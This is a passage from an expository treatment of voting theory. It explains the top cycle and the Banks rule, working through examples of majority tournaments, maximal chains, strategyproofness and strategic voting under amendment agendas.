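In the running example, we start with A and B, who have two wins each. D beats A, so we add D. C beats neither A nor B, but it beats D, so we add C next. The set now contains all four candidates, so the algorithm stops. In the three-voter election, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. We start with A, B and C, and since D beats none of them, the algorithm stops without adding D.

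The algorithm starts inside the top cycle and adds only candidates who beat somebody already in the set, so it never adds anyone from outside the top cycle. When it stops, everyone in the set beats everyone outside it, so the set is dominant and must contain the whole top cycle.

To count the wins, we read each of the m(m−1)/2 results once. Each time a candidate joins the set, we check that candidate's m−1 results to see who beats him or her. We make at most m(m−1) of these checks in total, or two for each pair, so the work grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

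We can find the top cycle from the scores alone. The proof about scores applies to any dominant set, so a dominant set of k candidates always consists of the k highest scorers. The k highest scorers get a total of exactly k(k−1)/2 wins from comparisons with each other and at most k(m−k) from comparisons with everyone else. Their scores add up to k(k−1)/2 + k(m−k) only if they all beat everyone else, so the top cycle consists of the k highest scorers for the smallest k at which the total reaches this maximum.

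| Number of top scorers, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total in the running example | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total in the three-voter election | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The running example reaches the maximum only at k = 4, and the three-voter election reaches it at k = 3.

### How the rule treats a cycle

If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that candidate. Otherwise it has at least three members. It cannot have exactly two, because one of them would beat the other as well as everyone outside the top cycle, and so would be a Condorcet winner.

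If the top cycle has three or more members, we can always arrange all of them in a circle so that each beats the next. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (Berchenko and Liu, 2026) traces this fact to a theorem that Camion published in 1959. In the running example, the circle is A, B, C, D and back to A.

The rule ranks everyone in the top cycle equally. A path of majority wins leads from each member to every other member. A shorter path, a larger majority or more wins earns no extra credit. The rule therefore excludes the candidates below the cycle but doesn't choose among those in it.

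### The case for electing the whole cycle

If a Condorcet winner, who beats every other candidate, should be elected, then by extension a group whose members all beat everyone outside it should contain the winner. *Complexities of Majority Voting* describes the top cycle as a set whose members "collectively" have the property of a Condorcet winner. Many authors call it the Smith set, after Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973). The argument is a strong reason to choose from within the top cycle, but a weaker reason to elect all of its members, because a rule that elects only some of them, as Copeland's does, respects the principle equally well.

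In 1976, Georges Bordes gave a reason to elect every member of the top cycle. His condition compares a field of candidates with a larger field that includes all of them. If x wins in the smaller field, and another candidate y from that field wins in the larger one, x must win in the larger one too. The idea is that x did at least as well as y in the smaller field, so if y is good enough to win in the larger field, x is as well.

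Suppose a rule satisfies this condition and follows the majority when there are only two candidates. If y wins in the full field and x beats y, then x wins in the field of x and y, so x must also win in the full field. So no loser beats a winner, which means the winning set is dominant and must contain the whole top cycle. The top cycle also satisfies the condition. If x wins in a smaller field that includes y, and y wins in the larger field, then x has a path to y and y has a path to everyone in the larger field, so x wins there too. The top cycle therefore has the smallest winning sets of all rules that meet both requirements.

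Whether we should accept the condition is less clear. We could reasonably expect one person with consistent preferences to satisfy it. In the running example, it requires us to elect D because D beats A, and then C because C beats D. Anyone who thinks a cycle makes some of these majorities less meaningful than others will want to stop before electing C.

Another argument comes from strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that always name a single winner and allow each of three or more candidates to win under some set of ballots. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, it sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer (2021) consider rules that may elect several candidates, with someone else choosing among them later.

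To decide when a voter prefers one winning set to another, Brandt and Lederer use a cautious comparison named after Fishburn. A voter prefers the set X to the set Y only if they prefer every candidate who is only in X to everyone in Y, and everyone in X to every candidate who is only in Y. One justification is that a chairperson will break the tie and the voter has no idea whom the chairperson favours. Under this comparison, a false ballot counts as a successful manipulation only if it can help the voter and cannot hurt them.

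For example, suppose two voters rank A-B-C, two rank C-A-B and one ranks B-C-A. Plurality, which elects whoever has the most first places, gives a tie between A and C. If the last voter submits C-B-A instead, C wins alone, which the voter prefers because they rank C above A. The top cycle elects all three candidates on the honest ballots and only C on the false one. The voter then loses the chance that B, their favourite, would win the tie-break, so the false ballot does not improve the result by Fishburn's comparison.

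No voter can manipulate the top cycle in this sense. Suppose honest ballots produce the winning set Y, and one voter's false ballot changes it to X.

- If X is part of Y, the voter must truly prefer everyone in X to everyone who dropped out. Going back to the honest ballot can then only help the members of X against the candidates who dropped out, so X beats them on the honest ballots too. X also beats everyone outside Y, because Y is dominant. X is therefore a dominant set smaller than Y on the honest ballots, which is impossible.
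- If X includes newcomers, the voter must truly prefer them to everyone in Y. The honest ballot already does all it can for the newcomers against Y, and they lost to everyone in Y. They still lose after the false ballot. Since X is now dominant, none of the candidates who beat the newcomers can be outside it, so X contains all of Y. But then Y beats both the newcomers and everyone outside X, so it is a dominant set smaller than X, which is again impossible.

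Brandt and Lederer's main result goes in the other direction and is much harder to prove. It covers all rules that depend only on the margins between candidates, including rules that use the size of each margin. They require that copying the whole electorate several times does not change the result, and that for every set of candidates there are some ballots for which exactly that set wins. (For the top cycle, the second condition requires majority ties, since without them it never has exactly two members.) The top cycle is the only such rule that no voter can manipulate. So any rule that meets these conditions and cannot be manipulated must ignore the size of the majorities, although this is not itself one of the conditions.

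This is probably the best formal argument for the top cycle, but "strategyproof" is a weaker guarantee here than it sounds. In the example, a voter who detests A and likes B only slightly more than C may well cast the false ballot to make C certain to win. Large winning sets also make the test easier to pass, because a manipulator can rarely be sure of gaining. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and everybody otherwise, also passes. Only the requirement that every set of candidates can win excludes this rule.

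### A winner whom every voter ranks below someone else

The main objection to the top cycle is that it can elect a Pareto-dominated candidate, one whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. In the running example, C is in the winning set although all five voters prefer B. C qualifies because it beats D, which beats A, which beats B. Copeland's rule and the Banks rule never elect a Pareto-dominated candidate.

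Brandt and Lederer accept that this is the rule's main disadvantage but consider it tolerable because it should seldom matter. The larger the electorate, the less likely all voters are to agree about any pair, and most real elections have a Condorcet winner, who is then the only member of the top cycle. This argument is convincing for public elections but less so for a committee of five, where unanimous agreement about two proposals is not unusual.

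They also point out a remedy, which Bordes considered in 1979. We remove every candidate whom all voters rank below the same rival, and then find the top cycle of the rest. In the running example, this removes C and elects A, B and D. The amended rule is still strategyproof in Fishburn's sense, but it would not be if we found the top cycle first and removed the dominated candidates afterwards. The remedy needs the vote totals, since the tournament does not show which wins were unanimous.

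However, the remedy works only when voters agree unanimously. Suppose we replace each ballot in the running example with a thousand copies, and one of the 5,000 voters then moves C just above B. B still beats C by 4,999 to 1, but C is no longer Pareto dominated and returns to the winning set. Most people who object to electing C in the original example would object here too.

### When the cycle takes in everything

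The top cycle is most useful when it is small, but it tends to grow with the number of options. Berchenko and Liu study elections in which a fixed odd number of voters, three or more, rank the candidates at random. As the number of candidates m increases, the probability that the top cycle leaves anyone out approaches 0, at the rate of 1/√m for three voters and faster for larger electorates. *Complexities of Majority Voting* calls random ballots a worst case, because real opinions have some structure, and even a slight tendency to agree on a left-right order makes cycles much rarer.

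But other kinds of structure make cycles more common. Suppose three people are dividing ten coins by majority vote. A division of 3, 3 and 4 loses to 4, 4 and 2, which the first two people prefer. That loses to 2, 5 and 3, which the second and third prefer, and this loses to the original division, which the first and third prefer. If coins can be split, every division loses to some other, because we can always take coins from one person who has some and share them between the other two. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) finds similar instability in votes on who should receive which object. With four people and four objects, there are 24 possible assignments, and the top cycle can contain 21 of them.

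The best-known result of this kind concerns policies that vary in two or more dimensions, such as a tax rate and a defence budget. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a majority cycle can generally be expected to include virtually every possible policy. The theorem assumes only that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey (1976) had covered the simpler case in which each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.

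We can illustrate this simpler case with policies as points on a plane and an odd number of voters. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If a policy x is not on a given median line, it loses to every point between x and its mirror image in that line. This is because a majority of voters have ideal points on the line or beyond it, and those ideal points are closer to any of these points than to x. An unbeaten policy would therefore have to lie on every median line, and usually no point does. For instance, if three voters' ideal points form a triangle, its three sides are all median lines, and they have no point in common.

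*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, to describe how majority votes can lead from any policy to any other when no policy is unbeaten. In that case, every policy x loses to some policy further from the centre of the yolk. To find one, we choose a median line at the edge of the yolk that has x and the centre on the same side, and move almost to the mirror image of x across that line. Repeating this takes policy as far from the centre as we like. Once it is far enough away, every voter prefers the target policy, so one more vote reaches it. This works even if every voter prefers the starting policy to the target.

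McKelvey concluded that the results seem to rule out the top cycle as a useful rule in models of interest to economists. They also suggested that whoever controls the order of votes could lead a majority to almost any outcome. Feld and colleagues argue that this power is limited in practice. The person setting the agenda would have to know everyone's preferences, and voters would have to act on tiny differences between proposals. Many legislatures vote on the status quo last, so the final outcome must either be the status quo or beat it. A single vote can also move policy away from the centre by at most the diameter of the yolk, so if the yolk is small, reaching an extreme outcome takes a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the plane.

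These are good reasons to expect real majorities to settle on policies near the centre. They are a better defence of majority voting than of the top cycle, which treats a path of two hundred votes the same as a path of two and so includes the extreme policies along with the central ones. A supporter of the rule can more plausibly reply that McKelvey's theorem is about all possible policies, while an election offers only a few. Five candidates occupy only five points on the plane, and one may well beat the other four. But for a council that can propose any tax rate and any budget, the top cycle rules out almost nothing.

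## The Banks rule: the tops of maximal chains

The top cycle counts every path of wins, however indirect, so it includes C in the running example. The Banks rule counts only wins that fit together without a cycle, and it excludes C. The rule is named after Jeffrey Banks, whose *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) studied which proposals can win when a committee votes on them in a fixed order.

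### Chains and maximal chains

A *chain* is a set of candidates that we can list so that each beats all those after it. In the running example, A-B-C is a chain, because A beats B and C, and B beats C. A, B and D do not form a chain, because each loses to one of the others. Any single candidate or pair is also a chain. C-D-A-B is a path but not a chain, because C loses to A and B.

A set of candidates is a chain exactly when it contains no cycle. If it contains a cycle, its members can't be listed so that each beats everyone after them, because the first member of the cycle in the list loses to another member further down. If it contains no cycle, one member must beat all the others, since a tournament without a Condorcet winner always has a cycle. We put that member first and repeat with the rest. The order is unique because only one candidate can come first at each step. A chain is therefore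 like one voter's ranking of some of the candidates, in which every comparison agrees with the majority.

Majority results may contain cycles overall even though large parts of them do not. The Banks rule starts with a set of candidates that is free of cycles, adds candidates until any further addition would create a cycle, and elects the candidate at the top. Different choices of candidates can lead to different tops, and the rule elects all of them.

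A *maximal chain* is a chain to which we cannot add another candidate, whether at the top, at the bottom or in between, without creating a cycle. A *Banks winner* is the top candidate of some maximal chain. We require the chain to be maximal because every candidate is the top of at least one chain, the one containing only that candidate, so a rule that elected the top of any chain would elect everybody. Since there are finitely many candidates, we can extend any chain until it is maximal, so there is always at least one Banks winner.

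*Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, by Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), describes a committee that might reach decisions in this way. The committee starts with a provisional decision and accepts a new proposal only if a majority prefers it to the current decision and to every earlier one. If a proposal beats the current decision but loses to an earlier one, its opponents can object that the committee already had something better and gave it up. In the running example, a committee that starts with C can move to A. D beats A but loses to C, so the committee stays with A. A committee with no memory could go from C to A to D and back to C. Miller and colleagues offer this mainly as an illustration and don't work out how each member would behave, but it gives a reason to care about chains, because each step improves on everything that came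 before.

### The maximal chains of the running example

The running example has twelve chains: the four single candidates, the six pairs, and the two triples A-B-C and B-C-D. Three of them are maximal:

- A-B-C. D cannot join, because A beats B, B beats D and D beats A.
- B-C-D. A cannot join, because it would complete the same cycle.
- D-A. B cannot join for the same reason, and C cannot join because A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

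All the other chains can be extended. For example, C can be added at the bottom of A-B or in the middle of B-D. The Banks winners are therefore A, B and D. *C1 Methods*, the documentation of the voting software pref_voting, uses the same tournament with other labels, and the program finds the same three chains.

C is not a Banks winner because it beats only D, so the only chains it can head are C alone and C-D. B beats both C and D, so B can join either chain at the top. A candidate x *covers* y when x beats y and also beats everyone y beats. A covered candidate is never a Banks winner. Suppose x covers y and y heads a chain. Everyone else in the chain loses to y, so x is not in it. Since x beats y and everyone below y, x can join at the top, so the chain is not maximal.

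The Banks rule therefore never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. If all voters prefer x to y, then x beats y. If y beats z, the majority who prefer y to z also prefer x to z, so x beats z as well. Hence x covers y. Covering depends only on the majority comparisons, so the rule still rejects C in the enlarged election where one of the 5,000 voters moves C above B but B still covers C.

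Under the Banks rule, a losing candidate can beat a winner, which cannot happen under the top cycle. C's supporters can complain that C beats D, yet D wins and C does not. The answer to them is that B beats C and every candidate that C beats. D's supporters had a better case against Copeland's rule, because no candidate that beats D also beats A.

### A test for a single candidate

To check directly that a chain is maximal, we have to check whether each candidate outside it could be inserted at any position. Showing that someone is a Banks winner is simpler, because only the top position matters. A candidate x is a Banks winner exactly when x heads a chain such that no candidate beats every member of it.

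One direction is immediate. If x heads a maximal chain, nobody beats every member, since anyone who did could join at the top.

For the other direction, suppose that x heads a chain K and no candidate beats every member of K. If K is not maximal, we can add candidates until it is. If another candidate y were at the top of the enlarged chain, y would beat everyone else in it, including x. Since x beats all the others in K, y could not be in K. Then y would beat every member of K, which contradicts our assumption. Therefore x is still at the top of the enlarged chain and is a Banks winner.

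Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, define a Banks winner by this condition. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *The structure of the Banks set*, call a set "externally stable" when no outsider beats all its members, and call any externally stable chain a "Banks trajectory". *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* (2007) uses that name only for maximal chains. The chain B-D is a Banks trajectory under the 1990 definition but not the 2007 one. A beats B but loses to D, and C beats D but loses to B, so nobody beats both. B-D is therefore enough to prove that B is a Banks winner, but it is not maximal because C fits between B and D.

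In practice, the only outsiders we need to check are the rivals who beat x, since anyone who loses to x cannot beat the whole chain. For each of these rivals, the chain must contain a candidate who beats that rival. Everyone below x in the chain must be a candidate x beats.

In the running example, the Banks rule selects A, B and D. The chain A-B is enough to select A, because only D beats A, and D loses to B. B-D is enough for B, because only A beats B, and A loses to D. D-A is enough for D, because only B and C beat D, and both lose to A. C beats only D, and B beats both C and D. B can therefore be added above C in any chain that C tops, so C is not selected.

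### Seven candidates

In the running example, C fails because a single rival covers it. A candidate that nobody covers can also fail, because the candidates it would need in its chain form a cycle. Miller and colleagues report that this cannot happen with six or fewer candidates. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven, labelled here in lowercase from a to g to distinguish them from the candidates in the running example.

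| Candidate | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, f, g | c, e |
| b | c, d, e, g | a, f |
| c | a, d, e, f | b, g |
| d | e, f, g | a, b, c |
| e | a, f | b, c, d, g |
| f | b, g | a, c, d, e |
| g | c, e | a, b, d, f |

The table is easier to remember as three layers. The top layer is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three beat d, the only candidate in the middle layer. Candidate d beats everyone in the bottom layer, which is another cycle in which e beats f, f beats g and g beats e. Candidates in the top layer also beat those in the bottom layer, except that e beats a, f beats b and g beats c.

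Three voters are enough to produce these results. One submits a-f-b-d-g-c-e, one b-g-c-d-e-a-f and one c-e-a-d-f-b-g. All three rank d exactly in the middle.

We can now test d, who loses to a, b and c. A chain headed by d can contain only d and some of e, f and g. To stop a from joining at the top, the chain must include e, because a's only other defeat is to c, who also beats d. Similarly, it must include f to stop b and g to stop c. But e, f and g form a cycle, so they cannot all be in one chain. Whichever one we leave out, a member of the top layer can join above d.

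Nobody covers d, because each of the three candidates who beat d loses to somebody d beats. But in any chain made up of candidates d beats, at least one of those three loses to nobody in the chain.

The top layer is much easier to deal with. Only c and e beat a, and b beats both of them, so the chain a-b is enough to show that a is a Banks winner. In the same way, b-c is enough for b and c-a for c. In the bottom layer, c covers e, a covers f and b covers g, so e, f and g cannot win. The Banks winners are a, b and c.

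The full list of maximal chains confirms this:

| Top | Maximal chains that include d | Maximal chain without d |
|---|---|---|
| a | a-b-d-g, a-d-f-g | a-f-b-g |
| b | b-c-d-e, b-d-g-e | b-g-c-e |
| c | c-a-d-f, c-d-e-f | c-e-a-f |

Brandt and colleagues count only the six maximal chains that include d, but the three in the last column are also maximal. In c-e-a-f, for instance, c beats the other three, e beats a and f, and a beats f. Adding b, d or g would create a cycle: a beats b, b beats c and c beats a; a beats d, d beats e and e beats a; or a beats g, g beats c and c beats a. The extra chains have the same tops as the other six, so the winners do not change.

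The list is complete if it covers the maximal chains with d and those without it. A chain that includes d cannot contain a with e, b with f, or c with g, since each of these pairs forms a cycle with d. It can also hold at most two members of each outer layer, which leaves only the six chains in the middle column. A maximal chain without d must contain one of those three pairs, since otherwise d could join it. If it contains a and e, then b and g cannot join, but c and f both can, which gives c-e-a-f. The other two pairs work in the same way.

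So d is in six of the nine maximal chains but at the top of none. The number of maximal chains can grow quickly with the number of candidates. Brandt and Grundbacher use a tournament of nine candidates that has 27 maximal chains. The candidates form three groups of three, with a cycle inside each group and another among the groups. A maximal chain takes two candidates from each of two groups. There are three ways to choose the groups and three ways to choose a pair from each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains. Listing every chain is impractical when there are many candidates, and deciding whether a given candidate is a Banks winner is hard in general.

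### With and without a Condorcet winner

If there is a Condorcet winner, the Banks rule elects only that candidate. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so any chain without the Condorcet winner can be extended by adding them at the top. Every maximal chain therefore has the Condorcet winner at its top.

If there is no Condorcet winner, every candidate loses to some Banks winner. To prove this, Miller and colleagues take any candidate x and a candidate z who beats x. The pair z-x is a chain, which they extend until it is maximal. The top of this maximal chain is a Banks winner. It cannot be x, because z beats x, so it must be a candidate who beats x.

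This applies to the Banks winners themselves, so each of them loses to another Banks winner. They therefore include a cycle, so there are at least three of them whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Miller and colleagues prove that we can always arrange all the Banks winners in a single circle in which each beats the next. The circle is A, B, D in the running example and a, b, c in the seven-candidate example.

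When there is no Condorcet winner, the Banks rule can therefore eliminate some candidates in the top cycle, but it always leaves more than one. An election for a single office would then need another way to choose among the Banks winners. Copeland's rule, by contrast, sometimes selects a single winner in this situation.

### Extra support never hurts a winner

A Banks winner who beats an additional rival remains a Banks winner if no other result changes. Suppose x heads a maximal chain K and now beats y after previously losing to y. Since x already beat everyone else in K, y was not in K. The results inside K are therefore unchanged, and K is still a chain with x at the top.

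We also have to check that nobody now beats every member of K. It can't be y, because x is in K and now beats y. It can't be any other outsider either, because their results against K haven't changed and K was maximal before. So K still passes the test, and x is still a Banks winner. If x gains several wins, we repeat the argument for each one.

This matters for voters because a voter who moves x up the ballot, without reordering the others, can change only x's own results, and only in x's favour. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) states the same property for losing candidates, who stay outside the winning set after losing one more comparison.

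The chain K may stop being maximal. Suppose D beats C in the running example instead of losing to it. C can then be added to the bottom of the chain D-A, because D and A both beat it. This gives the maximal chain D-A-C, with D still at the top.

However, D gains nothing from the extra win. A still heads A-B-C, and B heads B-D-C, so the winners are A, B and D as before. Copeland's rule is more responsive, because under it a winner who gains another win becomes the only winner. Brandt and colleagues describe the requirement that extra support should not remove a winner as one of the weakest of its kind. Satisfying it does little to recommend a rule, although a rule that violated it would be hard to defend.

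### Why the rule does not use the longest chains

A rule could instead use only the longest chains, on the grounds that they keep the most candidates in a consistent order. In the running example, A-B-C and B-C-D have three members each and D-A has only two, so this rule would elect A and B but not D.

D's chain is shorter only because C is running. Without C, A, B and D would form a cycle, and each would head a chain of two. All five voters rank C directly below B, and its entry lengthens A's and B's chains but not D's. It is hard to see why D should lose its place because of such a candidate. Under the Banks rule, C's entry makes no difference, because D-A is still a chain and no candidate beats both D and A.

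Counting the members of a chain has much the same effect as counting wins. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) makes the connection exact for groups in which one candidate beats all the others, whether or not the others form cycles. The largest such group headed by x consists of x and everyone x beats, so the candidates who head the largest groups overall are the Copeland winners.

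A longest-chain rule can even punish a candidate for winning more comparisons. Suppose there are five candidates, with these results:

- P beats R and S.
- Q beats P, S and T.
- R beats Q and S.
- S beats T.
- T beats P and R.

The majority comparisons contain these three cycles: P beats R, R beats Q and Q beats P; P beats S, S beats T and T beats P; and R beats S, S beats T and T beats R. Any four of the five candidates include all three members of at least one cycle, so no chain has four members. P heads P-R-S, a chain of the maximum length, so P is one of the winners under the longest-chain rule.

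Now suppose some voters move P up, so that P now beats T. This breaks the cycle of P, S and T and creates a chain of four, Q-P-S-T. Every other group of four still contains a cycle, so this is the only chain of that length. Q becomes the only winner, and P is no longer a winner because of the extra support.

The Banks rule elects P both times. At first, Q and T beat P, but R beats Q and S beats T, so nobody beats every member of the chain P-R-S. Once P beats T, only Q beats P, and the chain P-R is enough because R beats Q. Another chain has become longer, but this does not affect whether P is elected.

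### Brandt's characterization

Brandt shows that a condition called strong retentiveness, together with a preference for small winning sets, leads to the Banks rule. For any candidate y, every winner of an election among only the candidates who beat y must also be a winner in the full field. If nobody beats y, the condition requires nothing.

The Banks rule satisfies the condition. Suppose x is a Banks winner among the candidates who beat y. By the test, x heads a chain of these candidates, and no candidate who beats y beats every member of the chain. Every member beats y, so we can add y at the bottom. A candidate in the full field who beat every member of the longer chain would beat both y and the whole original chain, which we have just ruled out. So x is a Banks winner in the full field.

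Any other rule that satisfies the condition must elect all the Banks winners and may elect others. To prove this, we take a maximal chain with x at the top and work upwards from the bottom. First we keep only the candidates who beat the lowest member. Among those, we keep only the ones who beat the next member up, and so on until we reach x. This leaves the candidates who beat everyone in the chain below x.

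The only such candidate is x. If there were another, he or she could join the chain, above x if he or she beats x and directly below x otherwise, so the chain would not be maximal. Every rule elects a candidate who runs alone, so x wins the last of these elections. By strong retentiveness, x is then also a winner in each earlier election, back to the one with the full field.

For the chain B-C-D in the running example, we first keep the candidates who beat D, which are B and C. Of these, only B beats C, so B must be a winner. For A-B-C, we keep A and B, who both beat C, and only A beats B, so A must be a winner. For D-A, only D beats A, so D must be a winner too.

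The condition alone does not exclude any candidate, because a rule that always elects all of them satisfies it. The top cycle satisfies it too. Of the rules that satisfy the condition, the Banks rule has the smallest winning sets, just as the top cycle does under Bordes's condition. So the result is a reason to choose the Banks rule only for someone who also wants to elect as few candidates as the condition allows.

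Brandt uses the theorem to compare a family of rules. Each rule specifies which groups of candidates count. Every such group must have a head who beats all the other members, and the rule elects the heads of the groups that cannot be enlarged and still count. If only groups of one or two count, the rule elects everyone who beats somebody, which in the running example means all four candidates. If every group with a head counts, the rule elects the candidates whom nobody covers. If only chains count, we get the Banks rule.

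The last two of these give different winners in the seven-candidate example. The group d, e, f, g has d as its head, and adding any other candidate would leave it without a head, so d wins if every group with a head counts. The Banks rule excludes d because e, f and g form a cycle. Brandt proves that all the rules in the family satisfy strong retentiveness, given some technical conditions on which groups count. Therefore, none of them can have smaller winning sets than the Banks rule.

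The condition is easiest to justify when y is a serious contender. If y were about to win, a majority could object in favor of each candidate who beats y, and the best of those candidates seems to deserve a place among the winners. But the condition also has a stronger consequence. If only one candidate beats y, that candidate must be among the winners, whatever the results of the other comparisons. Copeland's rule violates this in the running example by rejecting D, the only candidate who beats A.

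Whether this counts against Copeland's rule depends on how much one win should be worth. D is a Banks winner only because it beats A, which it does by a single vote, and it loses heavily to B and C. If the D-A-B-C voter had ranked A above D, A would have beaten everyone and been the only Banks winner. Defenders of the Banks rule can reply that the same ballot is the only reason there is no Condorcet winner, and that A's claim to be the sole winner fails because D beats A.

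## Voting on candidates in sequence: where the Banks rule came from

Banks came to his rule by asking which proposals can win when a committee votes on them two at a time in a fixed order. If members back whichever proposal they like better at each step, the proposals that can win under some order are those in the top cycle. The Banks winners are the proposals that can win under some order if members instead look ahead to the final result.

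### The amendment agenda

In an *amendment agenda*, voters consider the candidates in a fixed order. The first candidate faces the second in a majority vote, the winner faces the third, and so on through the last candidate. Whoever wins the final vote wins the election. With m candidates, this takes m−1 votes.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* notes that Anglo-American legislatures generally use agendas of this sort. The candidates are versions of a bill. Under Robert's Rules, as Banks describes them, legislators first vote between an amendment to an amendment and the amendment itself, then between the winner and the original bill, and finally between the winner of that vote and the status quo. Llull's elimination procedure of 1299 is an amendment agenda for choosing people.

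At each vote, a *sincere* voter backs whichever of the two candidates they prefer. A *strategic* voter works out who would finally win after each possible result of the current vote, and votes for the result that leads to the final winner they prefer. Strategic voting here means choosing how to vote at each step, not submitting a false ranking of all the candidates.

### Sincere voting and the top cycle

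Suppose the five voters of the running example take the candidates in the order B, A, D, C and vote sincerely. A beats B by 3 to 2, D beats A by 3 to 2, and C beats D by 4 to 1. C wins, although all five voters prefer B to C. B lost the first vote, and eliminated candidates cannot return under an amendment agenda.

Depending on the order of the candidates, sincere voting can elect any member of the top cycle, but nobody else. An outsider cannot win because every member of the top cycle beats every outsider. Once a member comes up for a vote, the winner of that vote and of every later vote is therefore a member.

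We can arrange the members of a top cycle in a circle in which each beats the next. To elect a particular member x, we list them around the circle starting with x, reverse the list so that x comes last, and put any outsiders at the front. The first member to come up defeats whichever outsider is standing, each later member defeats the one before, and x wins the final vote. In the running example, the circle starting from C is C, D, A, B, and reversing it gives B, A, D, C.

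A chairperson who faces sincere voters can therefore get any member of the top cycle elected by choosing the order. A later position helps a candidate, who then has fewer opponents to defeat. The first candidate must beat every other candidate in turn, so only a Condorcet winner can win from that position.

### Looking ahead

We now take the same order, B, A, D, C, with strategic voters. Everyone votes sincerely in the last vote because nothing follows it, so C will defeat D but lose to A or B.

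In a vote between A and D with only C to come, A will win the election if A wins this vote, and C will win if D does. The voters are therefore really choosing between A and C, and A wins 3 to 2. The voter with the ballot D-A-B-C changes sides and votes for A. This voter likes D best, but a vote for D would help to elect C, the voter's last choice.

In the same way, B would survive a vote against D, because everyone prefers B to C. The first vote, between B and A, therefore decides which of them wins the election, and A wins that vote by 3 to 2.

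Working backwards like this becomes tedious with many candidates, but the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a short method in 1984. We keep the last candidate in the order, then move backwards, keeping each candidate only if it beats everyone kept so far. The final candidate we keep wins. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) is an earlier version of their paper.

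For the order B, A, D, C, we keep C, skip D because it loses to C, keep A because it beats C, and skip B because it loses to A, so A wins. For the order B, C, D, A, we keep A, keep D because it beats A, and skip C and B because both lose to A, so D wins. Sincere voters would have elected A from this order.

To see why the method works, suppose s is the candidate standing at some stage. We apply the method to the candidates still to come, and call the last one kept t. We claim that s wins the election if it beats everyone kept, and that t wins otherwise. The claim holds when only one candidate is still to come. Suppose it also holds after the next vote, in which s meets a newcomer x.

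- If x loses to someone kept from the candidates after x, a victory for x now would lead to t in the end. A victory for s would lead to s if s beats everyone kept, and to t otherwise. Since s beats t in the first case, the result is s if s beats everyone kept, and t if not. The presence of x makes no difference, so we can skip x.
- If x beats everyone kept from the candidates after x, a victory for x now would lead to x in the end. A victory for s would lead to s or to t, and x beats t. So s can win only by beating x as well as everyone already kept, and otherwise x wins. We therefore keep x, who takes the place of t.

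Repeating this step takes us back to the first vote, where s is the first candidate in the order. That candidate wins exactly when the method keeps it, which completes the proof.

### Banks's theorem

Banks proved that strategic voters can elect a candidate under some voting order if and only if that candidate is the top of a maximal chain. The proof is short given the method.

The kept candidates form a chain, because each beats everyone kept before it. No candidate beats all of them, since each skipped candidate lost to someone kept, and the last kept candidate beats all the other kept ones. By the test for a single candidate, the last one kept is therefore a Banks winner.

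Conversely, let x be a Banks winner at the top of a maximal chain. We order the candidates outside the chain first, followed by the chain from x down to its bottom member. Reading backwards, we keep every member of the chain, ending with x. Since the chain is maximal, no candidate before x beats every member of the chain, so x wins.

The running example has 24 possible orders. The table shows how many of them elect each candidate.

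| Winner | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 |

With strategic voters, the last position is the worst. The method keeps the last candidate first, and anyone who beats that candidate can stop it from winning, so only a Condorcet winner can win from the last position. Every other candidate the method keeps must beat the last one, so if the last candidate doesn't win, the winner is a Banks winner among the candidates who beat it. In the running example, the choice of last candidate determines the winner: D wins if A is last, A wins if B or C is last, and B wins if D is last.

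Banks separately treats legislatures that vote on the status quo last. A chairperson who cannot move the status quo from last place has less power than the theorem suggests, because the choice is limited to chains with the status quo at the bottom.

Banks's theorem also corrected an earlier conjecture. In 1980 Nicholas Miller showed that strategic voters never elect a covered candidate, and conjectured that they could elect any uncovered candidate under some voting order. Banks gave a counterexample with nine candidates. The seven-candidate example is another, since d is uncovered but strategic voters don't elect d under any order.

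### Memory in place of foresight

The committee with a memory accepts a new proposal only if it beats every decision the committee has already accepted. It follows the same steps as Shepsle and Weingast's method, except that the committee goes forwards through the order and the method goes backwards. Miller and colleagues call this a duality of memory and foresight. For example, if the committee considers C, D, A and B in that order, it starts with C, rejects D, accepts A and rejects B, so its final decision is A. Strategic voters also choose A when the order is B, A, D, C.

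They use the name "cycle avoiding trajectory" for the sequence of accepted proposals, which always forms a chain.

Thomas Schwartz, a political scientist whose comments Miller and colleagues acknowledge, thought that a new proposal should also have to beat the proposals the committee had rejected. With this change, the process could end anywhere in the top cycle. For example, with the order C, D, A, B, the committee would reject D because it loses to C, A because it loses to D, and B because it loses to A, so C would remain the decision. Miller and colleagues reply that if the committee puts each accepted proposal into effect for a while, members have more reason to compare new proposals with those than with ones it rejected immediately.

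### When members write the agenda

So far, someone other than the voters has fixed the order, and it has included every candidate. In many committees, though, members decide what to propose. Miller and colleagues consider a committee in which the status quo is on the agenda from the start and any member may add proposals. Once nobody wants to add another, members vote strategically, taking the newest proposals first and the status quo last.

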